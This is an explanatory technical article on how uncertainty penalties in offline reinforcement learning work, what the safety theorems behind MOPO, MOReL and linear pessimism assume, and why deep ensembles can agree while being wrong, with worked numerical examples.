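# How reliable are the uncertainty estimates that penalize unfamiliar actions?

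## What an uncertainty penalty does

An uncertainty penalty is an amount that a learning algorithm subtracts from the estimated value of an action because the estimate is uncertain. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers call the general approach pessimism, because it assumes that an action will turn out worse than estimated when little data supports the estimate. The penalty is meant to keep the agent away from actions whose consequences it cannot predict. But the size of the penalty is also estimated, so how well it protects the agent depends on how accurate that estimate is.

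### Learning from a fixed dataset

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a robot's position and speed or a patient's latest test results. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards, with future rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. If the Q-values are correct, the agent can act well by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

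Agents usually learn Q-values by trial and error, which is harmless in a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that it can do real harm when the environment includes patients or students, since people are hard to simulate accurately and an agent that knows little will make bad choices early on. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning a policy from a fixed dataset, typically logs of how people or an older system behaved, without trying out new actions.

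*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with learning from logs in terms of "what if" questions. To do better than the behavior in the logs, the agent has to act differently, so it has to estimate the value of actions that the logs contain rarely or never. Such actions are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the model's training data.

### How a policy drifts toward overestimated actions

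Take Q-learning, the textbook method. Each record in the dataset holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each record the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′,

which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The trouble sits in the maximum. It runs over every action possible in s′, including those nobody ever took there, and for those the "value" is whatever the neural network happens to extrapolate. Some extrapolations come out too low and some too high, and the maximum favors the high ones. Suppose ten untried actions are all really worth 5, and the estimates carry independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 9.6, even though none of them is biased on its own.

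The inflated number then enters the target for the preceding state, so the error spreads backward. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the total error after one round of training is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state from the previous round. With γ = 0.99, new errors of at most 1 per round can add up to 100.

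Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and showed how much it harms performance. They trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on three kinds of data: a million steps of varied, noisy behavior, the experience of another agent as it learned, and a million steps from a trained expert. In all three experiments, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that gathered the data. In the second, both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, and the only difference was that one of them chose the actions that produced it. The offline agent still did worse in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon switched to non-expert actions whose values it had extrapolated too high, and it failed to learn the task.

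Choosing the actions matters so much because it lets an agent correct its mistakes. If the agent acts on an inflated estimate, it gets a lower reward than it predicted and revises the estimate. An agent trained offline can't try the action, so it never gets this correction. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. When Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert data for another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, its Q-values were large and positive but its actual returns were negative, and adding samples did not close the gap.

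Those experiments are old now, but the mechanism persists. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still identifies estimating the value of state–action pairs missing from the data as the field's key challenge. Methods that first learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and often the reward, have a similar problem, because training steers the policy toward states and actions where the model wrongly predicts good outcomes.

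### What the penalty is supposed to notice

One remedy is to force the policy to stay close to the logged behavior. This helps, but a strict constraint rules out good unfamiliar actions along with bad ones. An uncertainty penalty is, in principle, more selective. If the uncertainty estimate is large where data are sparse, subtracting it lowers values that extrapolation may have inflated and barely changes well-supported ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the penalized value as the estimated reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus a term that grows with the uncertainty at the current state and action. Because the penalized values are used to compute the targets for earlier states, a familiar action that leads to unfamiliar states also loses value.

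When agents can experiment, designers often add the uncertainty estimate as a bonus instead of subtracting it as a penalty, so that the agent visits uncertain places and collects data there. Levine and colleagues argue that pessimism requires much better uncertainty estimates than exploration does. An exploring agent needs its range of plausible values to include the good behavior, and it does little harm if the range also includes a lot of bad behavior. For a pessimistic agent, the range has to reflect how far each Q-value can be trusted.

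The penalty also has to be based on the right kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

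A small experiment by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, shows why it matters here. Their agent faces a slot machine with two arms. Every record in the dataset comes from one arm, which pays out half the time. Each payout on that arm is as unpredictable as a coin toss, yet the data settle the odds. About the other arm the data contain nothing. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble, several models fitted to the same task, and read the disagreement between the models' average predictions as epistemic uncertainty. It came out about ten times larger on the unseen arm, as it should. Had they penalized the spread of payouts instead, the charge would have fallen on the arm the agent knew best. (Someone might want that, out of dislike for gambling, but it would not protect against ignorance.)

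The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two classes of data overlap when described by one feature, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. Adding a second feature separates the classes but spreads the same data over a larger space with more gaps, so epistemic uncertainty is high instead. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites recent doubts about whether the two can be separated cleanly in large models. According to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in the field usually take epistemic uncertainty to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. That definition leaves out any mistake common to every plausible setting of the parameters.

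### Three forms of penalty

The most direct form subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty:

penalized value = estimated value − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is the estimated uncertainty, and the penalty weight λ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of u. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies this penalty at every step of a rollout, a sequence of imagined steps that a policy takes inside a dynamics model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) successfully adapts the method to train policies for physical robots from offline data. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses distance from the nearest recorded data as u, so the penalty is zero in well-covered regions, and increases λ from half to twice its base value as the distance grows.

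A second option is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest of their estimates. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, note that if the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of N is on average about the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This multiple plays the role of λ and depends only on N. By their formula, it is roughly 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for five hundred. Adding networks therefore makes the agent more pessimistic, but the effect of each extra network shrinks quickly.

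Alternatively, the method can block actions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state–action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the method can guarantee that the dynamics model's prediction lies within a set distance of the truth. An unknown pair sends the imagined agent to a state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward and stays permanently.

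Yu and colleagues prefer subtraction because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the rollout. But under subtraction, a high enough estimated value can outweigh any fixed penalty, and extrapolation error produces such values. A threshold ignores the estimated value. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines subtraction with a threshold in its analysis. The penalty is proportional to the uncertainty below the threshold and equals the largest value any action could have above it, so no action's value can outweigh the penalty once the threshold is crossed.

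### Two actions

Suppose a hospital's records contain thousands of cases of dose A and none of dose B. The agent estimates A's value at 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. B's true value is −100, but the agent estimates it at 12, so without a penalty it picks B.

With λ = 1, A's penalized value is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the agent estimates B's uncertainty at 8, B's penalized value is 12 − 8 = 4, and the agent chooses A. If it estimates B's uncertainty at 1, B's penalized value is 12 − 1 = 11, and the agent chooses B. The doses and the penalty rule are the same in both cases.

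The other forms of penalty also depend on the uncertainty estimate. If five networks value B at 0, 8, 12, 16 and 24, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 8. Judged by its lowest estimate, 0, B loses to A. If the values are instead 10.5, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 13.5, the mean is still 12 but the standard deviation is 1. The lowest estimate is now 10.5, and B wins. Similarly, a threshold of 2 blocks B when the uncertainty is 8 and allows it when the uncertainty is 1.

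B's estimated value is off by 112. An uncertainty of 8 is only a fourteenth of that error, but it is enough to save the patient. Formal guarantees require a penalty that covers the whole error, though for this one choice any penalty above 7.5 would be enough.

Calibration on average is a poor guide to whether an uncertainty estimate will work as a penalty. Calibration, the usual standard for such estimates, is agreement between stated uncertainty and the actual frequency or size of errors. Suppose that, of 1,000 test inputs, 990 are familiar with errors of 0.5 and 10 are unfamiliar with errors of 10.5, so the average error is 0.6. A model that reports an uncertainty of 0.6 for every input is perfectly calibrated on average, but a penalty built on it is useless because it lowers every action's score by the same amount. A model whose reported uncertainties are all a tenth of the true errors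 is badly calibrated, but it ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs correctly, and making λ ten times larger fully corrects the penalty.

The agent can correctly rank B as the less familiar dose and still choose it, as it does when it estimates B's uncertainty at 1 and A's at 0.5. Subtracting the penalty makes the agent reject B only if λ exceeds the gap in estimated value divided by the gap in uncertainty. This threshold is 7 / 7.5, or about 0.93, when B's uncertainty is 8, and 7 / 0.5 = 14 when it is 1. If B's uncertainty is estimated at or below A's, no λ makes the agent reject B. Choosing λ is also difficult, because a weight of 14 would rule out many harmless actions too.

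Some evidence suggests that ensembles penalize unfamiliar actions more than familiar ones. An and colleagues trained ten Q-networks on HalfCheetah data and compared the penalties for actions sampled from the policy that generated the dataset and actions sampled uniformly at random. The random actions received a much larger penalty throughout training, and the gap widened as they added networks. Random actions are an easy test, though. A policy that searches for high values will find actions like B, which are unfamiliar and also look good.

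### Missing danger and penalizing safe novelty

If the agent underestimates the uncertainty of a dangerous action, it takes the action. In the example, it gets −100 instead of 5, a loss of 105. The agent can also overestimate the uncertainty of a harmless action and reject it for a worse one. If B had really been worth 12, the agent would have lost 7 by rejecting it.

The second mistake is hard to detect, because an agent that never takes B never gets evidence that B was fine. Some of these mistakes are built into the method. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can flag a state as unknown even where the model is accurate, because it cannot guarantee that accuracy. Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was among the bigger obstacles to better benchmark scores. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites findings that policies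 generalize better when they cover more states and actions, and infers that pessimism may hinder generalization.

On Ni and colleagues' slot machine, an agent with a large enough λ pulls the familiar arm forever, even when the other arm pays more. They compared it with an agent that has no penalty, trains across all the models in the ensemble, and adjusts to what it observes once deployed. That agent tries the unseen arm briefly and then commits to one arm. It does slightly worse than the penalized agent when the unseen arm is bad and clearly better when it is good. They then scaled the approach up to 33 benchmark datasets, where it performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods overall and set new best results on 7. The scaled-up method still uses uncertainty estimates to stop imagined rollouts when the uncertainty gets too high, but it doesn't penalize the policy for reaching that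 point.

This is a serious case against routine pessimism, but it rests on tasks where a bad try does little harm. On the slot machine, a bad try wastes one pull in a hundred. Suppose the agent also has to choose between the two doses a hundred times, and B is as likely to be worth 12 as −100. Trying B once and then keeping the better dose gains 700 if B is good and loses 105 if it is bad, so on average the experiment is well worth doing. This calculation assumes that gains on other occasions can make up for a loss of 105, which they can't if the −100 stands for a patient's death.

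## What the safety guarantees assume about the estimate

In the example of the two doses, the penalty saved the patient when the agent estimated B's uncertainty at 8, but not when it estimated 1. The main theorems about pessimistic agents assume that the uncertainty estimate is at least as large as the actual error, which rules out the estimate of 1. Under that assumption, they show that a penalized policy will do roughly as well in reality as its penalized score indicates.

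### A lower bound on the real return

The theorem behind MOPO, Yu and colleagues' method, compares a policy's real return with its model return, which is the total discounted reward the policy would earn if the learned model were correct. Sum(π, x) denotes the expected discounted total of a quantity x over the steps that a policy π takes inside the learned model.

To find the gap between the two returns, let the policy run in the learned model for j steps and then switch to the real environment. If the switch comes at the very start, the result is the real return. If it never comes, the result is the model return. Delaying the switch by one step replaces a single real transition with a modeled one, and adding up all these replacements gives an exact equation:

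model return − real return = γ · Sum(π, G)

Here G(s, a) measures how much more the next state the model predicts is worth in reality than the one that really follows. Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the policy's real value, which is unknown. But G can't exceed c · d(s, a), where d is the distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states, and c reflects how much value can depend on the difference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, d can be the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Then c is 1 / (1 − γ), the most that any state can be worth, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

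The assumption about uncertainty enters at this point. Yu and colleagues call u an admissible error estimator if

u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

With λ = γc, it follows that

real return = Sum(π, r − γG) ≥ Sum(π, r − λu) = penalized return.

The middle inequality is the only step that uses admissibility. It makes the penalized return a lower bound on the real return for every policy, including the one that training selects.

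The main theorem follows in a few lines. The learned policy has the highest penalized return, so its real return is at least the penalized return of any other policy π. That in turn is π's model return minus λ · Sum(π, u), and the model can undervalue π by at most the same amount again. Hence

learned policy's real return ≥ π's real return − 2λ · Sum(π, u).

If π is the policy that produced the data, u should be small along its path, and the learned policy should do at least nearly as well as π.

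A penalty that satisfies the theorem can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99, so a model that misplaces one percent of the probability reduces the policy's reward at that step by 0.99, almost the full range. Total variation also doesn't measure how far off a prediction is. If the real next state is certain and the model predicts a single, slightly different state, total variation is 1, its maximum. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that measures the distance between the predicted and actual states, but it requires a known limit on how fast value changes between nearby states, which they write is generally impossible to verify.

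The paper acknowledges that its analysis assumes access to an "oracle" that estimates the error, while its program uses a heuristic without guarantees. A person also chooses λ in the program.

### What a shortfall costs

Suppose u is too small in some places. Let δ(s, a) be the shortfall, which is d − u where the distance exceeds the estimate and 0 everywhere else. Then u + δ is admissible by construction, and the same proof gives

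real return ≥ penalized return − λ · Sum(π, δ).

The dose example is a one-step case. B's value was overestimated by 112 and its estimated uncertainty was 1, so the shortfall was 111. Subtracting that shortfall from B's penalized value of 11 gives −100, B's true value.

Small shortfalls add up over many steps. With λ = 99 and γ = 0.99 again, if u falls short by 0.01 at every step, the discounted total of δ is 1. The bound then drops by 99, when the largest possible return is 100. If the same shortfall occurs on only one step in a hundred, the bound drops by about 1.

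The comparison with another policy π loses two terms:

learned policy's real return ≥ π's real return − 2λ · Sum(π, u) − λ · Sum(π, δ) − λ · Sum(learned policy, δ)

If π is the policy that produced the data, the term with Sum(π, δ) mostly concerns familiar actions, and there is some reason to hope that it is small. The last term is more worrying, because training chooses the learned policy. The exact equation for the gap between returns shows how the choice goes wrong:

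penalized return = real return + Sum(π, γG − λu)

With an admissible u, the added sum is never positive, so a policy can't gain from the model's mistakes. Where u is too small, γG − λu can be as high as λδ. Training maximizes the left-hand side, so between two policies with equal real returns, it favors the one whose simulated steps contain more overestimation that the penalty doesn't offset. Where the model underestimates an outcome, a small u does not inflate the score.

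A large enough λ restores the guarantee if u never falls below a fixed fraction of the true distance. Yu and colleagues advise raising λ when the heuristic underestimates the error. But where u is close to zero and the error is not, no reasonable λ is large enough.

### Why accuracy on the data does not settle it

Comparing the estimated uncertainty with the actual errors on held-out records measures the average shortfall on the data. The bound depends instead on the average shortfall over the states and actions that the learned policy leads to.

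Jiang and Xie give the standard lemma that connects such averages. The average error under one distribution is at most the average under another, multiplied by the largest ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's for any state–action pair. This ratio can be very large. Suppose one record in 10,000 comes from a region where δ is 0.5, and δ is zero everywhere else. The average shortfall on the data is 0.00005, so the bound for a policy that followed the data's distribution would fall by about 0.5, with λ and γ as before. If the learned policy instead spends half its discounted time in that region, its average shortfall is 0.25, which is 5,000 times larger. Its bound then falls by 2,475, which makes it useless because no return can exceed 100.

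The check would probably not reveal the problem either. A set of 10,000 held-out records contains one record from that region on average, and more than a third of such sets contain none. If the dataset has no records from the region, the ratio is infinite, and good results on held-out data provide no evidence about the policy's errors there.

The proof needs the inequality only at the state-action pairs that the learned policy and the comparison policy visit. But nobody knows which pairs the learned policy will visit until training ends, and by then the estimate has already influenced it, so the definition of admissibility covers every state and action.

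### MOReL's guarantee

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, relies on a detector of unknown state–action pairs instead of a graded penalty. The detector must label a pair known only if the model's total variation distance from the truth is at most a fixed α. In the theorem, the HALT state gives the worst possible reward, −R_max, at every step, so no real outcome can be worse.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its real value by at most

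2γ · R_max · α / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors in the estimated starting state. The square in the denominator makes the requirement on α strict. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from −100 to 100, and the expression equals 19,800 · α. An α of 0.01 gives 198, nearly the whole range. To bring the possible overestimate down to about 20, α has to be 0.001.

The pessimistic model can also undervalue a policy, and because of discounting, the error is larger the earlier the policy reaches an unknown pair. In the same example, this can add up to 73 to the learned policy's loss if the best policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 100, but little more than 1 if it does so at step 500. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct environments where the data miss part of what the best policy does and every offline method loses nearly as much as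 their bound allows.

If the detector marks a known pair as unknown, the policy may lose reward, but the limit on overestimation still holds. If it marks an unknown pair as known, the model's error there can exceed α, and the theorem holds only with α raised to that error. A single pair with an error of 1 raises the limit from about 20 to 19,800. A policy that rarely visits the pair would lose far less than that, but training may well lead the policy there.

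In experiments with simulated robots, the pessimistic model behaved as the theorem predicts. Kidambi and colleagues tracked each policy throughout training, and its value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its value in the real simulator. This is encouraging evidence about those tasks, but it does not verify the assumption, because the detector they used in practice compares ensemble disagreement with a hand-tuned threshold and can't guarantee any particular α.

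### Where a valid estimate can be computed

For some simple classes of problem, a known formula gives an estimate that provably covers the error. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes tasks that last H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Its algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), clips the result to the range of possible values, and picks the action with the highest score. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, still uses this algorithm to explain pessimism.

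Jin and colleagues call Γ a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the possible datasets, the error of the estimate is at most Γ(s, a) for all states, actions and steps at once. Their theorem then limits how much worse the learned policy is than the best one:

loss ≤ 2 · (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

The proof uses validity to remove what Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. The policy and the errors in the value estimates both come from the same dataset, so the policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated, as the maximum does in Q-learning.

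For example, a slot machine might have 101 arms whose payouts vary with a standard deviation of 1. One arm pays 0.5 on average, and the data contain 10,000 pulls of it. The other 100 arms pay 0 on average, with one recorded pull each. The highest of those 100 recorded payouts will average about 2.5, so an agent without a penalty almost always picks an arm that pays 0 on average. A penalized agent could subtract 4 / √N from each arm's average recorded payout, where N is the number of recorded pulls of that arm. With probability above 99%, this penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate for every arm. The good arm then scores about 0.46, while an arm with a single recorded payout of 2.5 scores −1.5.

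The theorem bounds the loss here at 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, and this bound would stay the same if the other arms had even less data, as long as the penalty remained valid. The bound depends only on the data along the best policy's path, even though the algorithm isn't given that path. Jin and colleagues also show that, in the linear problems described next, no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and the length of the task.

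When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, a valid penalty can be computed from visit counts in the same way. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a sharper version based on the variance of the outcome divided by the number of visits. The variance is aleatoric, but dividing it by the count makes the penalty nearly vanish with enough records, even for an unpredictable action. Such an action needs more records than a predictable one before the agent can trust its estimated value.

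The method also extends to problems with too many states to list, if they are linear. Here d known numbers, called features and written as a vector φ(s, a), describe each state–action pair, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The valid penalty is

Γ(s, a) = b · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ adds up the products φφᵀ over all records, plus the identity matrix, and b is a scaling factor. Suppose there are two features and 99 records, all with φ = (1, 0). Another action with features (1, 0) gets a penalty of 0.1b, even if nobody ever tried it. An action with features (0, 1) gets the full b. The low penalty on the untried action is justified, because in a linear problem the features determine its value. So a valid penalty need not fall on everything new. Jin and colleagues extend the result to a richer family, kernel methods, which can represent curved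 relationships.

These results require the data to come from the environment where the policy will run. Any mixture of policies may have collected the data, even one that changed during collection, but the guarantee no longer applies if the environment changes after collection ends.

### Why the proofs stop short of neural networks

The linear theorem assumes that the features are fixed in advance and correct, so its guarantee does not carry over to a neural network that learns its features from the data. If two actions differ in a way that never mattered in the data, the network may give them nearly identical features. The formula will then assign a small penalty to an action about which the data contain no information.

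The proofs also require the family of functions used to estimate values to meet a condition, usually Bellman completeness. As Jiang and Xie explain it, if you take any value function in the family and compute the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the result must also belong to the family. Adding functions to the family can make the violation worse, because each new function has to satisfy the condition too. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, a more flexible model can only bring the best available fit closer to the truth. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which a standard method for estimating values diverges even with infinite data and a family that has a single adjustable number and contains the right answer.

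Even where a valid penalty exists, it may be too large to be useful. The scaling factor b in the linear case is proportional to d · H · √log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded runs. If the unspecified constant is 1, then with d = 10 features, tasks of H = 100 steps, K = 10,000 runs and ξ = 0.05, b is about 4,450, while the largest possible total reward is 100. If each feature marks one state–action pair, a pair needs about 2,000 records at a given step before its penalty falls below 100. Splitting the data between steps reduces the dependence on d to √d but leaves fewer records per step.

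For more complex families, Jin and colleagues warn that the same kind of proof can produce an excessively large b. For a network with millions of parameters, the penalty could be so large that clipping would reduce almost every action's value to zero, leaving the agent no basis for choosing. Practical estimators avoid this by giving much smaller penalties, but the proofs no longer cover them.

### A worst case over plausible worlds

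The guarantees so far all rely on a separate judgment about each state–action pair. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use complete models of the world instead. Their idealized agent starts with a prior probability for each model in a large set and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the world. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

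Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor (a person or a policy known to be safe) who can act in its place. At each step, the agent randomly samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs, then computes the reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero, but neither result includes a bound on how long this takes.

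The safety theorem concerns an event E that has not yet happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its life, though the mentor still might. Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. The number c is the prior probability of a particular alternative, relative to that of the true model.

In this alternative, the world is identical to the real one until E happens, and from then on every reward is zero. Until E happens, every observation fits the alternative as well as it fits the truth, so no evidence can make the alternative less plausible relative to the truth. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the alternative in the set. Causing E is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent does something else or turns to the mentor. For the hospital with no records of dose B, the alternative is a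 world in which B is fatal, and all the hospital's records are consistent with that world.

Designers don't have to describe E to the agent, or even think of it, because the theorem covers any event that is simple enough to compute relative to the agent's set of models. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes. The agent also does more than copy the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

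The theorem holds only if the true world is among the agent's models. If it is missing, w is zero and the bound is meaningless. Cohen and Hutter can make the set of models so broad that the assumption is harmless, for example by including every world that a computer program could simulate, but then no real machine can calculate the agent's beliefs. Even if the set includes the true world, β may need to be extremely close to 1. If w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Designers would not know w or c, although a long initial period in which only the mentor acts would in effect raise w.

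A handful of networks trained on the same records is a far smaller set of models, and ordinary training does not ensure that at least one of them predicts disaster for dose B.

### How far newer theory relaxes the assumption

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the guarantees less demanding in several ways. Jiang and Xie's 2025 review describes bounds that depend on the errors a given family of functions can make, rather than on the largest ratio between probabilities. In the linear case, the data only need to cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses. To estimate the return of one fixed policy, covering that policy's average feature vector can be enough. These bounds can stay finite even when the policy takes actions that never appear in the data. They reduce how much data the agent needs, but they still depend on choosing the right family of functions.

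*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) improves how an agent acts on its uncertainty. Suppose two worlds are plausible. In the first, action A is worth 10 and action B 9.9. In the second, A is worth 1 and B 11. One common form of pessimism acts as if the real world were the one whose best action is worth least. Here that is the first world, so the agent chooses A and may get only 1. Comparing each action's worst case instead gives 1 for A and 9.9 for B, so the agent chooses B and gets at most 0.1 less than the best action would have given. The paper derives a decision rule aimed at this second kind of robustness, which Cohen and Hutter's agent also has. But the analysis starts from a set of plausible value functions already built from the data, and if that set leaves out the true one, even the better rule guards against a set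 of worlds that doesn't include the real one.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that penalties on individual state–action pairs overlook uncertainty about the dynamics as a whole. It treats the dynamics model as a random variable and includes that uncertainty in the objective that the policy maximizes. In support of the usual penalties, it cites a finding that prediction error in unfamiliar regions is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. A high correlation should help a penalty rank most actions correctly, but it is not enough for the theorems, because the correlation can be high across thousands of state–action pairs even when the estimate is far too small on the few that the policy chooses.

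## Why ensemble members can agree and all be wrong

The known formulas don't give a usable uncertainty estimate for neural networks, so many practical methods penalize disagreement within an ensemble of networks instead. This approach relies on the networks agreeing where data are plentiful and disagreeing where data are missing. Plentiful data usually do make the networks agree. Where data are missing, their disagreement depends on what makes the networks differ, which may have little to do with how wrong they are.

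### How a deep ensemble produces an estimate

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) set out the standard method. Several copies of one network design, five by default, start with different random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each copy is trained separately on the whole dataset, with the records in a different random order. Every network outputs a probability distribution, and training rewards it for giving a high probability to what actually happened. The ensemble's prediction is the average of these distributions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still describes the method this way, with the same architecture and data for every member and only the random seeds changed.

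When the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction is then

average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means.

Suppose five networks predict means of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 9. The total variance is 9 + 0.4 = 9.4. The 9 is the noise variance the networks have learned, so it counts as aleatoric. The 0.4 is the variance of the five means, which measures how much the networks disagree. A penalty would use its square root, about 0.63, as the epistemic uncertainty.

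When networks predict categories, the usual measure of their disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and one bit when two categories are split fifty-fifty. If two networks both predict fifty-fifty, their disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one gives all the probability to the first category and the other gives it all to the second, the average is again fifty-fifty, but the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

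Ensemble members differ because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Bootstrapping can add a third difference by giving each network its own dataset, drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. A bootstrapped dataset of the original size contains only about 63% of the distinct records. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse and the other two sources of difference were enough.

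Bootstrapping also can't add information that the data lack. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the example of an environment where every recorded reward is zero. Every resampled dataset then contains only zero rewards, so all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

Ensembles worked well in early tests. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 18.7% with ten. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, which fit none of the categories the networks had learned. The averaged predictions for letters became less certain as the ensemble grew. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

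### A feature that never varies

Linear regression shows how agreement can arise without any evidence behind it. Suppose the true outcome is

y = 2x₁ − 10x₂,

where x₂ is the amount of a drug that no patient in the records received. In the training data x₂ is therefore always zero. Each member of the ensemble predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns the two weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. For every record, the adjustment to w₂ is

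−(step size) · (prediction − y) · x₂.

Since x₂ is zero, so is the adjustment. All the members learn that w₁ is 2, and each keeps whatever w₂ it started with.

If the starting values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' predictions for a patient with x₂ = 3 have a standard deviation of 0.3. The members predict that the drug has an effect of about zero, but its true effect is −30, so their error is about a hundred times their disagreement. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent subtracts 0.3 from a value that is about 30 too high.

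Adding members only makes the estimate of the 0.3 more precise. Shuffling or bootstrapping the records changes nothing, because x₂ is zero in all of them. It is also zero in the held-out records, so no test on them would reveal the error. A single record with a nonzero x₂ would determine the weight, since this example has no noise, but an offline agent can't collect one.

Weight decay, a common technique for discouraging needlessly complicated solutions, makes the problem worse by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. The data pull w₁ back toward 2 but don't affect w₂, so w₂ keeps shrinking. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.1%, less than 1% of w₂'s starting value is left after 5,000 steps. The disagreement at x₂ = 3 then falls from 0.3 to about 0.002, while the error stays at about 30.

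Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this result. It concerns linear models with more weights than records and no noise, trained by gradient descent from random weights with standard deviation α. The disagreement at an input x is exactly

α · (length of the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce).

In the drug example, that part has length 3 and α is 0.1, which gives 0.3 again. The formula does not use the true weights. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 features and 20 records, and the measured variances were typically within 2% of the predicted ones.

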